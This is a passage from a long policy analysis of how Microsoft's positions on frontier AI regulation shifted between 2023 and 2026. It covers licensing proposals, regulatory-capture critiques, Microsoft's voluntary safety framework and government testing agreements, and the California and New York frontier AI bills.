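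The self-interest reading can be tested against changes in Microsoft's business. While the company depended on OpenAI's models, a licensing requirement that slowed OpenAI's challengers would have suited it. Licensing became less attractive once Microsoft was building models that might need a licence. If Microsoft was following its interests, its requests should have shifted at around the same times as its business, and the costs of the rules it wanted should have fallen mostly on others.

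### The objections of 2023

Many of the early critics were thinking of open-source developers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google sold access to models kept on their own servers, and Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the launch that they already faced competition from many open-source models. GeekWire wrote that the proposal had "natural barriers" that could protect established companies from future competition.

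Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, was much harsher. In a Washington Examiner article excerpted in the institute's *How Google and Microsoft’s push for regulation could stifle competition*, he said the rules would crush new entrants and "absolutely decimate open source software providers of AI systems", which he thought had no way to comply. He told Axios that LLaMA, the language model Meta was preparing to release for commercial use, was the "canary in the coal mine".

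The argument behind this is stronger than the rhetoric, because a licence needs a holder who controls the model and answers to the regulator for what happens to it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people can change and run it, and nobody is in that position. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a start-up that published its models, told Axios that his company could be open about a model's performance, limits and risks but couldn't know exactly how the wider community would use it. He was reluctant to draw a line that let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research and shut out most other developers. He also thought licensing was premature because regulators first had to know what they were measuring, and he wanted more money for NIST to work that out.

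Some large companies also disliked the idea of licensing. In a submission to the White House that July, IBM called it "an enormous obstacle" and asked for every existing agency to become an AI agency, a position close to Google's. The simplest version of the capture story does not easily explain this opposition. Google had its own frontier models, its own cloud and plenty of lawyers, so a licence should have protected it about as well as it protected Microsoft. Either Google misjudged its interests or the benefit to a large company was less obvious than Thierer supposed.

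It may have been less obvious partly because other industries can capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. An agency with the power to refuse licences might come under their influence instead of Microsoft's, and use that power to keep AI out of those industries.

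Wei and colleagues cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen among those who alleged regulatory capture in 2023, along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They question the sincerity of some of these accusations because the accusers seemed to be serving their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, for example, and Meta was giving away LLaMA. (The relationship between Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz didn't stay hostile, and they issued a joint statement on AI policy in November 2024.) The critics' interests don't make them wrong, but it would be unfair to hold Microsoft's interests against its argument and overlook theirs.

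### Can a rule suit Microsoft and still be right?

The journalist Jeremy Kahn put the charge to Smith in Europe in June 2023. *The atom bomb or the airliner?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Smith compared licensing AI developers to licensing drivers. Everyone who wants to drive needs a licence, and millions of people have managed to get one, so a licence for AI developers needn't shut out open-source projects. Smith also said that governments, not companies, write the rules, and he hoped that governments would find a way to serve more than one goal.

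Neither answer is very convincing. A driving licence is cheap and the test is the same for everyone. In the same conversation, Smith had recommended civil aviation as the model for international AI regulation, and Kahn noted that only a handful of companies sell airliners, partly because the safety standards are so hard to meet. On who writes the rules, the experts interviewed in 2024 worried most about influence exerted before drafting begins.

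A better defence is that a rule can benefit its proposer and still be sound. Economists who study regulation tell a story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. The R Street Institute applies the story to AI and casts the safety advocates as the Baptists. The story is usually told as a warning, but the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drinking. If frontier models could help someone make a virus, testing them before release may be worthwhile even if Microsoft gains customers as a result.

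Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, so a company that persuades a government to adopt a good policy hasn't captured it. Some industry involvement is desirable because regulators need the expertise. Most of their interviewees didn't think that US policy on general-purpose AI had reached the point of capture, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. By this definition, the Blueprint was at most an attempt at capture, because Congress never enacted the licence. Its critics were making a claim about Microsoft's motives and the proposal's likely effects.

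In the Blueprint, Microsoft also proposed duties for its own data centres and tried to leave room for competitors. Developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from, and a licensed operator wouldn't have to be a "hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft".

These duties are weaker evidence of good faith than they appear. Stigler's incumbent also willingly bears the costs of regulation, because they burden its competitors more. Microsoft's support for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would count against the self-interest reading. Limiting the rules to a small number of models is a stronger argument against that reading. A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a licence, and one that can't would fall outside the law. But this argument holds only while the threshold stays at the frontier, and the limit doesn't help a developer that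 wants to publish the weights of a frontier model.

Within hours of Microsoft's December 2026 announcement, the charge resurfaced in Windows Central, a news site about Microsoft's products. In *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, Endicott (2026) wrote that the company's push for rules looked more like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". He also accused Microsoft of double standards because it didn't follow the rules it was proposing to Congress. The two complaints are partly in tension, because if Microsoft falls short of its own rules, it will also have to spend money to meet them.

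The main objection of 2023 also applies less well to the new plan, since Microsoft, according to Constantin, wants to exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. But one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited a broad open-source exemption as an example of how companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. A critic could thus attack Microsoft first for including open-weight models and then for exempting them. Both complaints may have merit, but they can't both be evidence of the same plan to shut out rivals.

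### Five questions that separate the readings

The three readings lead to different expectations about what Microsoft did after 2023.

| Question | If Microsoft was consistent | If it retreated | If it followed its interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Microsoft drop licensing? | No, or only in favour of another rule that lets a government stop a release | Yes, as real legislation came closer, and with little explanation | Yes, once a licence would burden its own models and OpenAI's more than it held back rivals |
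| Did it oppose state bills milder than its own proposal? | Only because states had written them; it would back the same duties in Congress | Yes, or it kept quiet while its trade groups opposed them | It opposed new costs for itself and OpenAI and accepted duties it already met |
| Did it back preemption with no federal standard? | No | Yes, openly or through trade groups | Yes, unless it could get a federal law that burdened its rivals more |
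| What does signing the EU Code show? | It accepts real duties where one set of rules covers a large market | It accepts rules when refusing them is costly | Compliance is cheap for a large company and protects its European sales |
| Does the 2026 plan restore the 2023 demands? | Yes, in substance | No, or only after the main fights over state laws | Only the demands that fall mostly on others or bring customers to its cloud |

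The legal power Microsoft asks for matters more than whether it calls that power a licence, because it could drop the word and still ask for a rule that lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market. The timing of any change also matters. If Microsoft stopped asking for licences before it had models of its own to protect, retreat would explain the change better than self-interest.

State bills are harder to use as evidence, because a company that wants a single national regime can oppose any state law without contradicting itself. Microsoft would be consistent if it objected to having fifty different rulebooks, but not if it objected to mandatory testing or to penalties as such. Where only a trade association spoke, it may be impossible to tell what Microsoft wanted.

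Preemption is the best test of whether Microsoft's positions are consistent. A company that wants one national regime has no reason to favor a law that blocks state rules without replacing them. Microsoft could have accepted such a law as a first step towards a national regime, but then it should have named the federal duties it wanted in return.

Microsoft's signature on the EU Code is weak evidence of its motives by itself, since the company might have signed for any of the reasons in the table. The signature would be stronger evidence if Microsoft had also asked for similar duties in the United States, where it had no need to.

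The 2026 plan cannot settle whether Microsoft retreated in 2024 and 2025, since the company could have retreated and later come back. The plan is more useful for testing whether Microsoft acts out of self-interest, because some of the ideas around it could cost the company a lot of money. Constantin reports that Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI should perhaps be "in a national lab rather than at a company like Microsoft". That would take business away from Azure, but Smith said "maybe", and about a date several years off, so he risked little by saying it.

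## Whether Microsoft stopped asking for licences

Microsoft was still asking for licences on 26 October 2023, when it set out its safety policies in a paper for the British government ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. It supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models and wanted licence holders to share safety information promptly with "their regulators". The regime would cover development as well as deployment, although Smith had told Senator Ossoff six weeks earlier that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. If Microsoft narrowed its position in September, it had not continued to do so by late October.

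Over the next two and a half years, Microsoft mainly asked Washington for things other than licences. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and share safety test results. This gave Microsoft part of what it had wanted from a licence. In February 2024, Microsoft sent NIST comments on the agency's tasks under the order (Microsoft, 2024). NIST had asked technical questions, so the comments are a poor guide to what Microsoft thought about licensing, but they contain a possible reason to doubt it.

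Microsoft told NIST that there was no widely recognised scientific way to prove that an AI test measures what it is supposed to measure. It described the evaluation of emergent abilities, those that developers don't expect, as "currently anecdotal". In the Blueprint, Microsoft had wanted to replace the compute threshold with a capability threshold before long, but a regulator can't apply a capability threshold without valid tests. A company with this view of the science could reasonably have decided that licensing was premature, as Ben Brooks of Stability AI had argued in 2023. In its comments, though, Microsoft cited the problem as a reason for NIST to work on better tests.

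### The statement with Andreessen Horowitz

On 1 November 2024, Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. They offered seven policy ideas, on regulation, competition, open-source software, public data, copyright, government investment and training for workers. They didn't ask for licences, a new regulator or compulsory testing.

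They did offer a general test for new rules: "Regulation should be implemented only if its benefits outweigh its costs." They wanted lawmakers to count "unnecessary bureaucratic burdens to startups" among the costs. Few people would object to this in principle, but its effect depends heavily on who has to prove what. Suppose that compulsory testing of frontier models would cost developers $100 million a year, and that a disaster it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The testing would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a disaster by one in ten thousand. Nobody can prove whether it would, so lawmakers could pass the rule only if they were willing to rely on expert judgement.

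In 2023 Microsoft argued that new law was needed because developers couldn't fully predict what their models would do. But under a strict cost-benefit test, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to delay legislation.

The four men also wanted laws on AI harm to focus on "the risk of bad actors misusing AI", and regulation to deal with applications and misuse. Some of the 2023 checklist is compatible with this. Testing whether a model could help an amateur make a virus helps prevent misuse, and it needn't burden start-ups if the law covers only a few frontier models. But a focus on misuse leaves out models that behave dangerously without anyone misusing them. Microsoft had taken that risk seriously enough in 2023 to ask for monitoring that would keep deployed models under human control.

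The joint statement by Horowitz and colleagues conflicts most clearly with the Blueprint in its passage on competition, which says developers should have the "freedom to choose how to distribute and sell their AI ...". In context, this is partly a complaint about rules that favour one platform over another, but the statement makes no exception for dangerous models. The Blueprint would have limited this freedom for frontier models by tying deployment to the assessed risk and licensing models for "permitted uses".

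Microsoft's position on open-source models also changed. In September 2023 Smith told senators that he had no answer to the danger from small open-source models. Fourteen months later he signed a joint statement saying that open models offer "the promise of safety and security benefits" because more people can check them for flaws, and that regulators should protect them. Both could be true, since outside scrutiny may make a model more secure while open access makes it easier to misuse, but the statement covers only the benefits. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to support open models. By October 2023 it was hosting Meta's Llama 2 on its cloud, according to the paper it wrote for the British summit.

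The absence of a licence from the joint statement isn't surprising and doesn't amount to a renunciation. A joint statement contains only what both sides will sign, the signatories acknowledged that their companies "might not agree on everything", and Andreessen had been among those who alleged regulatory capture in 2023. But Nadella and Smith, the two people best placed to commit Microsoft to a policy, could have signed a narrower statement about start-ups' access to data and computing power. Instead, they endorsed a general standard for AI regulation that would have been hard for the Blueprint's main proposal to meet.

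### Requests to the Trump administration

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal duty to report large training runs. That duty was similar to the third demand on the 2023 checklist, so Microsoft now had a reason to ask for a new one if it still wanted it.

Microsoft had an opportunity to ask for licences again when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March 2025. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), which drew on a summary of Microsoft's filing, the company asked for investment in AI infrastructure, training and access to data. It also wanted faster federal permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electricity grid, better protection against AI fraud and more attention to the cybersecurity of AI applications. It supported NIST and the CREATE AI Act,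 a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data.

Axios didn't mention a licence, a regulator or compulsory testing. This is only moderate evidence that Microsoft left them out, because a filing can contain more than its summary, although a company usually puts its main requests there. Some rivals used the same consultation to ask for preemption of state laws. Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention preemption, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

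In its 2025 filing, Microsoft was still pursuing two aims from the 2023 Blueprint. It wanted the government to build on NIST's risk management guide and to give academics access to computing power. It kept the parts of the Blueprint that placed no new legal duties on developers.

Smith testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the "AI race". His written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), named three priorities for Congress and the federal government: advancing AI innovation, spreading the use of AI through the economy, and exporting American AI to allies. Licensing wasn't among them. He had made much the same three-part case that January, in an essay on American AI published in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

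Smith again described AI as a stack of technologies. In 2023 he had used the stack to explain what rules each layer needed, but now he used it to explain where companies needed government help, writing that the country had to "support the private sector at every layer". The change is most obvious for data centres. Microsoft had once proposed requiring their operators to hold a federal licence. In 2025 Smith complained that building them involved several agencies and "complex, unpredictable, multi-year reviews", and asked for standard procedures, clear timelines and a lead agency.

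A company can want both quick building permits and strict security licences. Microsoft had good reason to care about permits, since it was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year. Smith also estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians within a decade. The hearing was about computing and competitiveness, so no witness would have been expected to present a full plan for AI safety. Still, Smith could choose which priorities to present to the senators, and in September 2023 he had begun with safety and security.

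In *Transcript*, for Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that Smith, Altman and the two other witnesses had urged a "hands-off approach" to AI. He saw a notable shift in posture among some of the industry leaders, including Altman. Smith favoured a government role more than Altman did on at least one point. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness whether the country needed NIST to support the development of standards. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith said yes, according to the committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Supporting standards through NIST was a smaller role than Smith had wanted for government in 2023, because NIST writes guidance and has no power to keep a model off the market.

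### Voluntary promises

Microsoft also made promises about its own conduct, the first of them while it was campaigning for a licence. In July 2023 it joined other AI companies in making voluntary commitments at the White House. It then added some of its own, which *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) presented as a way to strengthen the wider system. One was to support a publicly accessible national registry of high-risk AI systems.

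Microsoft (2023) made fourteen commitments in the detailed list dated 19 July. The eighth was that it "will support the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models, which Microsoft explained would include a new regulator. The ninth was to support customer checks. Microsoft wasn't then offering voluntary promises as a substitute for law, since one of the promises was to seek a law. It set no end date. Someone has to ask for a licensing regime before anyone can develop it, and Microsoft had been one of the most vocal in asking. That weakens the possible defence that Microsoft had nothing to support by 2025 because no regime was under development.

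Other commitments covered practices that the Blueprint would have made compulsory. Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before it began training any highly capable model. It also promised to have independent experts test such a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and to share summaries of the results with "key stakeholders". For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to OpenAI's own test results. Microsoft had no frontier model in 2023, so its strictest promises applied to models it hadn't built yet. In the meantime, it reviewed OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, through the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, set up in 2021.

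Microsoft's later plans for its own models are in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company first issued in February 2025 and revised a year later. The framework grew out of commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers had made in May 2024. It works in stages:

1. Microsoft screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It does this during and after the first stage of training, after later training and before release, and at least every six months.
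2. If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it for more specific dangers. The original version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. Microsoft rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before release.
4. Executives, or people they delegate, decide whether to release the model. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment.

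Suppose a Microsoft model can help moderately skilled hackers find a series of unknown software flaws and use them against a power grid. Microsoft would rate that risk as high. It might train the model to refuse such requests, or give only a few trusted customers access at first, and then test it again. If the rating fell to medium, executives could approve the release after judging that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Under the Blueprint, a regulator would have heard about the hacking ability during training, and the model would have needed a licence. Under the framework, Microsoft makes the decision and then publishes information about the model's risk rating.

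The framework is in some ways more developed than the Blueprint. In 2023 Microsoft never settled how a law could set a threshold based on capabilities, which nobody can know before training. The framework avoids this problem by combining several criteria, a design that a regulator could copy. Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, and any model it alters using more than a third of the computing power used for the original. It then uses the benchmark results to decide which models need closer examination.

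Other parts are looser. Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and is still researching how to test for them. When it rates a model, it considers how much the model adds to tools people already have, including open-weight models. This makes sense for a single release, but if every developer does the same, each can point to the others' models and overall risk can keep rising. The commitment to outside testing is also weaker than in 2023, when Microsoft promised it before release. Now Microsoft's own experts, who are independent of the model's development team, decide when to involve outside specialists, and those specialists sometimes only review tests Microsoft has run.

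### The government testing agreements

Microsoft's agreements of May 2026 gave governments a role in testing. The American partner was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Developers often give CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed so that it can see what the models can do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By the time of the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and could run tests in classified settings.

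This gives Microsoft help that ordinary outside testers couldn't provide. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that testing for threats to national security depends on expertise that only governments have. A private firm may not know, for instance, which details of a weapon are hard to obtain. Microsoft and NIST would also develop shared methods and datasets for finding unexpected behaviour. In Britain, Microsoft and the AI Security Institute agreed to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. The institute described this as "two-way collaboration", according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

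CAISI's findings don't bind Microsoft. NIST wrote that the agreements would encourage "voluntary product improvements". Neither NIST nor Microsoft announced a duty to submit every frontier model, to wait for results before release, or to fix problems testers find. If CAISI found the hacking ability in the example above, it could warn Microsoft and other parts of the government, but the agreement as announced wouldn't let it stop the release.

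By the end of that month, Microsoft's voluntary measures compared with the 2023 checklist as follows.

| 2023 demand | Closest voluntary measure | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Executives approve each release | Microsoft alone |
| New regulator | Government institutes test models but can't give orders | Nobody |
| Notice of training runs | A safety plan before training, with no promise to notify the government | Microsoft alone |
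| Risk assessments | Screening and closer assessment under the framework | Mainly Microsoft |
| Testing before release | Internal tests, some outside tests, and the US and UK agreements | Mainly Microsoft |
| Deployment controls and monitoring | Safeguards, gradual release and checks for abuse | Mainly Microsoft |
| Licensed data centres and customer checks | A promise to support customer checks | Nobody |
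| International cooperation | Joint research with government institutes | The parties, by agreement |

Microsoft met most of the demands that a company can meet by itself. The demands for a licence, a regulator and licensed data centres require legislation. But Microsoft could have acted on the demand for notice of training runs without waiting for Congress, by promising to notify CAISI.

Microsoft mainly enforces its framework itself, but it faces some outside pressure. It revised the framework after the EU had completed its Code of Practice and California and New York had passed their frontier laws, and it listed several changes that aligned the framework with regulation. Authorities in those places may therefore have some influence over how Microsoft follows it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and might do so over a broken public promise.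 One of the 2023 commitments was more open to outside enforcement than the rest, because Microsoft said it would confirm in its customer contracts that it followed NIST's risk management guide, and a customer could try to enforce that in court.

### A change of view or a change of administration

Microsoft's requests in 2025 suited the new administration well. Axios described the government as moving from caution to "full-throttle acceleration", and in his May testimony Smith praised three of Trump's recent executive orders. This may suggest that Microsoft dropped licensing because Trump had won, but it doesn't prove it.

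Nadella and Smith signed the joint statement four days before the election, when Biden was president and Kamala Harris might well have succeeded him. Microsoft may have been preparing for either result, but it can't have been responding to a new government. The change of administration better explains what came afterwards: the talk of a race, the emphasis on permits and exports, and Microsoft's apparent failure to ask for a replacement when Trump ended the duty to report training runs.

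A stalled Congress explains the timing better. In September 2024 Blumenthal's framework was still a proposal. Microsoft could have decided during 2024 that a licence had no chance and that its lobbyists should work on something else. That would explain its silence but not its support for principles that conflict with a licence, such as the freedom to distribute models, because a company can give up on a bill without adopting its opponents' arguments.

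Microsoft might also have changed its mind on the merits, and the weakness of AI tests, which it described in its comments to NIST, would have been a respectable reason. But Microsoft had argued for licensing in a 42-page paper, and it could have briefly explained why it no longer did. Nadella and Smith didn't explain the change or mention the earlier proposal in their joint statement.

If commercial self-interest changed Microsoft's position in 2024, its cloud business is a more likely reason than its models. Microsoft had hired Suleyman early that year, but in November it still had no frontier model of its own to protect from a licence. It had a stake in OpenAI, but it had also had one when it proposed licensing. Its growing cloud business wanted start-ups as customers, and in the joint statement Microsoft described its data centres as an affordable platform for them.

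Microsoft seems to have stopped asking Washington for a licence sometime between October 2023 and November 2024, without saying so. It had a natural opportunity to revive the idea, or at least to call for compulsory testing, when it announced the government agreements in May 2026. Crampton wrote then that testing for the gravest risks "must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", but she didn't ask for a law.

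## What Microsoft and its trade groups said on state frontier bills

Congress passed no licensing law after 2023, so state legislators wrote their own frontier bills. Microsoft said very little about these bills under its own name. Trade associations, including at least one that Microsoft belonged to, commented on them extensively, and nearly all of their comments were hostile.

### The bills and the 2023 checklist

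Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan, good cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance.

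The bill also created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and update the definition of a covered model. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model. If a model caused deaths, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could owe a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained on $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

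Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He still wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

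Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The new bill relied on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift from liability to transparency in other states' bills.

Under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on each new model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't set a standard for the frameworks to meet. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced the signing on 29 September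 2025, a year after the veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. It required them to write and follow a safety protocol, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A milder version became law that December. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says negotiators quietly removed an audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence. The final law, in force from 1 January 2027, has nearly the same definitions, duties and enforcement as California's, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

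| 2023 demand | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | No, but a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | No | No, but a similar release ban |
| New regulator | A board that issues guidance and updates the scope | No; an existing emergency office receives reports | No; the attorney general enforces |
| Notice of training runs | Partly: a safety plan before training, which the attorney general sees | No | No |
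| Risk assessments | Yes, before release | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes, under the developer's own protocol |
| Testing before release, with outsiders | Developer's assessment, plus an outside audit of compliance | Developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Under the developer's own protocol |
| Deployment controls and monitoring | Safeguards and a full shutdown capability | Developer follows its own framework; incident reports in 15 days | Developer follows its own protocol; incident reports in 72 hours |
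| Licensed data centres, customer checks | Customer checks but no licence | No | No |
| International cooperation | No | No | No |
| *Not on the checklist:* penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| *Not on the checklist:* whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the bills would have required a developer to ask the state for permission. The release bans come closest, but they let the developer judge its own model, and the state intervenes only if it disagrees with that judgment.

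SB 1047 still matched a good part of the checklist, including a new public body, a plan before training, risk assessments, outside scrutiny and customer checks. In some ways it also went further than Microsoft had. The Blueprint proposed emergency brakes only for AI that runs critical infrastructure, while SB 1047 would have required them for every covered model. SB 1047 also addressed whistleblowers and liability, which the Blueprint didn't mention.

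I would not make too much of the liability, though.

Any legislator who took up the Blueprint would have had to add a penalty, because a licensing law without one would be unenforceable. The senators' framework that Smith praised in September 2023 would have let injured people sue AI companies, while SB 1047 left enforcement to the state.

SB 53 required much less than Microsoft had proposed. Microsoft first published its own safety framework in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law. SB 53 is broader than the "license to deploy" Smith described to Senator Ossoff in only one important way: it covers models a developer uses internally and never sells.

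### Microsoft's own statements

Microsoft's clearest known position on any of the three bills is second-hand. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that a Microsoft lobbyist said the company was officially neutral on SB 1047 but preferred a national law.

Microsoft was neutral on the bill, unlike its peers. Google and Meta publicly opposed it. OpenAI came out against it that August, arguing that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks. Anthropic offered to support it in return for extensive changes.

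The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) mentions lengthy letters to lawmakers from Meta, Microsoft and Google. It quotes hostile passages from Meta's and Google's letters but doesn't describe Microsoft's requests, which could have been anything from technical corrections to a rewrite. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* lists Microsoft among companies that were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to groups that were, without specifying which applied to Microsoft. Lobbying disclosures are of limited help here because companies in California report which bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

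Microsoft also had a more specific reason to care about SB 1047. According to The Markup, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model early, to a few thousand users in India, without approval. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. This is one whistleblower's account, but it describes the kind of failure the joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to catch.

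Microsoft has no known public position on SB 53. It isn't on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents from two days before the 2025 session ended. Transformer's account of the lobbying on the RAISE Act names several opponents, but not Microsoft.

Microsoft's preference for national law explains its neutrality on SB 1047 fairly well, but not why it said nothing in favour of the parts it had proposed. In July 2023 the company had promised to support customer checks, which the bill required. It could have told Wiener that the checks were right and that it wanted Congress to adopt them nationwide.

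Microsoft was willing to back a state AI bill that suited it. In 2024 California was also considering AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content, a practice the Blueprint had recommended. A trade group representing Microsoft and Adobe called the bill "unworkable" that April. According to TipRanks' *Tech Giants like Microsoft Back AI Transparency Bill*, the companies reversed their position after lawmakers amended it.

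### The case against SB 1047

Ten groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), signed a letter against SB 1047 on 8 May 2024. The letter, published by SIIA (2024), doesn't list the groups' members. Lovely named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as members of TechNet but didn't mention Microsoft. This evidence isn't enough to attribute the letter to Microsoft, but the letter is still useful for seeing how far the industry's case conflicted with the Blueprint.

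The conflict was sharpest over cloud computing. The associations objected that operators of computing clusters would have to collect personal data from prospective customers and predict how they intended to use the chips. In August they warned in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* that customers would leave American cloud providers. By September the coalition was asking Newsom for a veto and calling the customer checks "industry-killing" in a letter published by CCIA (2024). Yet Microsoft had proposed such checks for its own cloud business in 2023. The complaint about prediction has some merit, since a customer can lie about its plans. But an operator can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives it a reasonable idea of whether the customer could carry out a frontier training run.

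The associations also opposed the new state regulator. They thought it would duplicate or contradict NIST's work, and that standards should come before legal duties. This was a reasonable point in May 2024, but it depended on Biden's executive order, which Republicans had promised to revoke, as Lovely noted. Anthropic also disliked the proposed regulator and asked Wiener to remove it.

At that stage, a developer could avoid some of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model was not hazardous. The associations thought nobody could be certain enough to sign. Wiener later dropped the perjury penalty. In a second letter, from 30 August, SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association argued more generally that no standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse. Microsoft had told NIST something similar in February. If they were right, though, a regulator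 couldn't have decided whether to grant a licence either, so the objection would apply at least as much to Microsoft's licensing proposal as to Wiener's bill.

In the August alert, the associations compared developers to engine makers required to guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car with their engine. The bill didn't require such a guarantee. Its earlier text required "reasonable assurance", under which full certainty wasn't needed, and the associations acknowledged that the amended version required "reasonable care". They also complained that the bill's definition of critical harm was broad enough to cover automated phishing. Since the harm had to involve mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, only an extraordinarily large phishing campaign could have qualified.

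Their argument about open-weight models was better. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train away its safeguards. Wiener amended the shutdown rule to exclude models outside the developer's control, but developers still had to consider what others might do with a model before publishing it. Meta said this would discourage it from releasing models like Llama. Smith had raised the same problem in 2023 without solving it.

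### The case against SB 53

Microsoft's connection to the opposition is much clearer for SB 53. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 21 August 2025, which lists Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the alliance (BSA, 2025).

BSA said that a single national law would be best, but most of its letter addressed the bill's substance. It first objected that SB 53 regulated foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build applications, instead of high-risk uses. BSA argued that the same model might help run a hospital or write a recipe, and that these uses call for different precautions. This is true, but it is hardly an argument against rules for models, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most of its users want recipes. The Blueprint had proposed separate rules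 for applications and models for this reason.

BSA also opposed the outside audits that the bill then required from 2030, saying that there were few accepted methods for auditing AI and that auditors would need access to trade secrets. It preferred internal assessments. Microsoft's 2023 position was closer to the bill's, because Microsoft wanted outside experts to test frontier models. Auditing differs somewhat from testing, since an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own rules and a tester checks what the model can do. But auditing is arguably easier, and the bill gave auditors more than four years to prepare.

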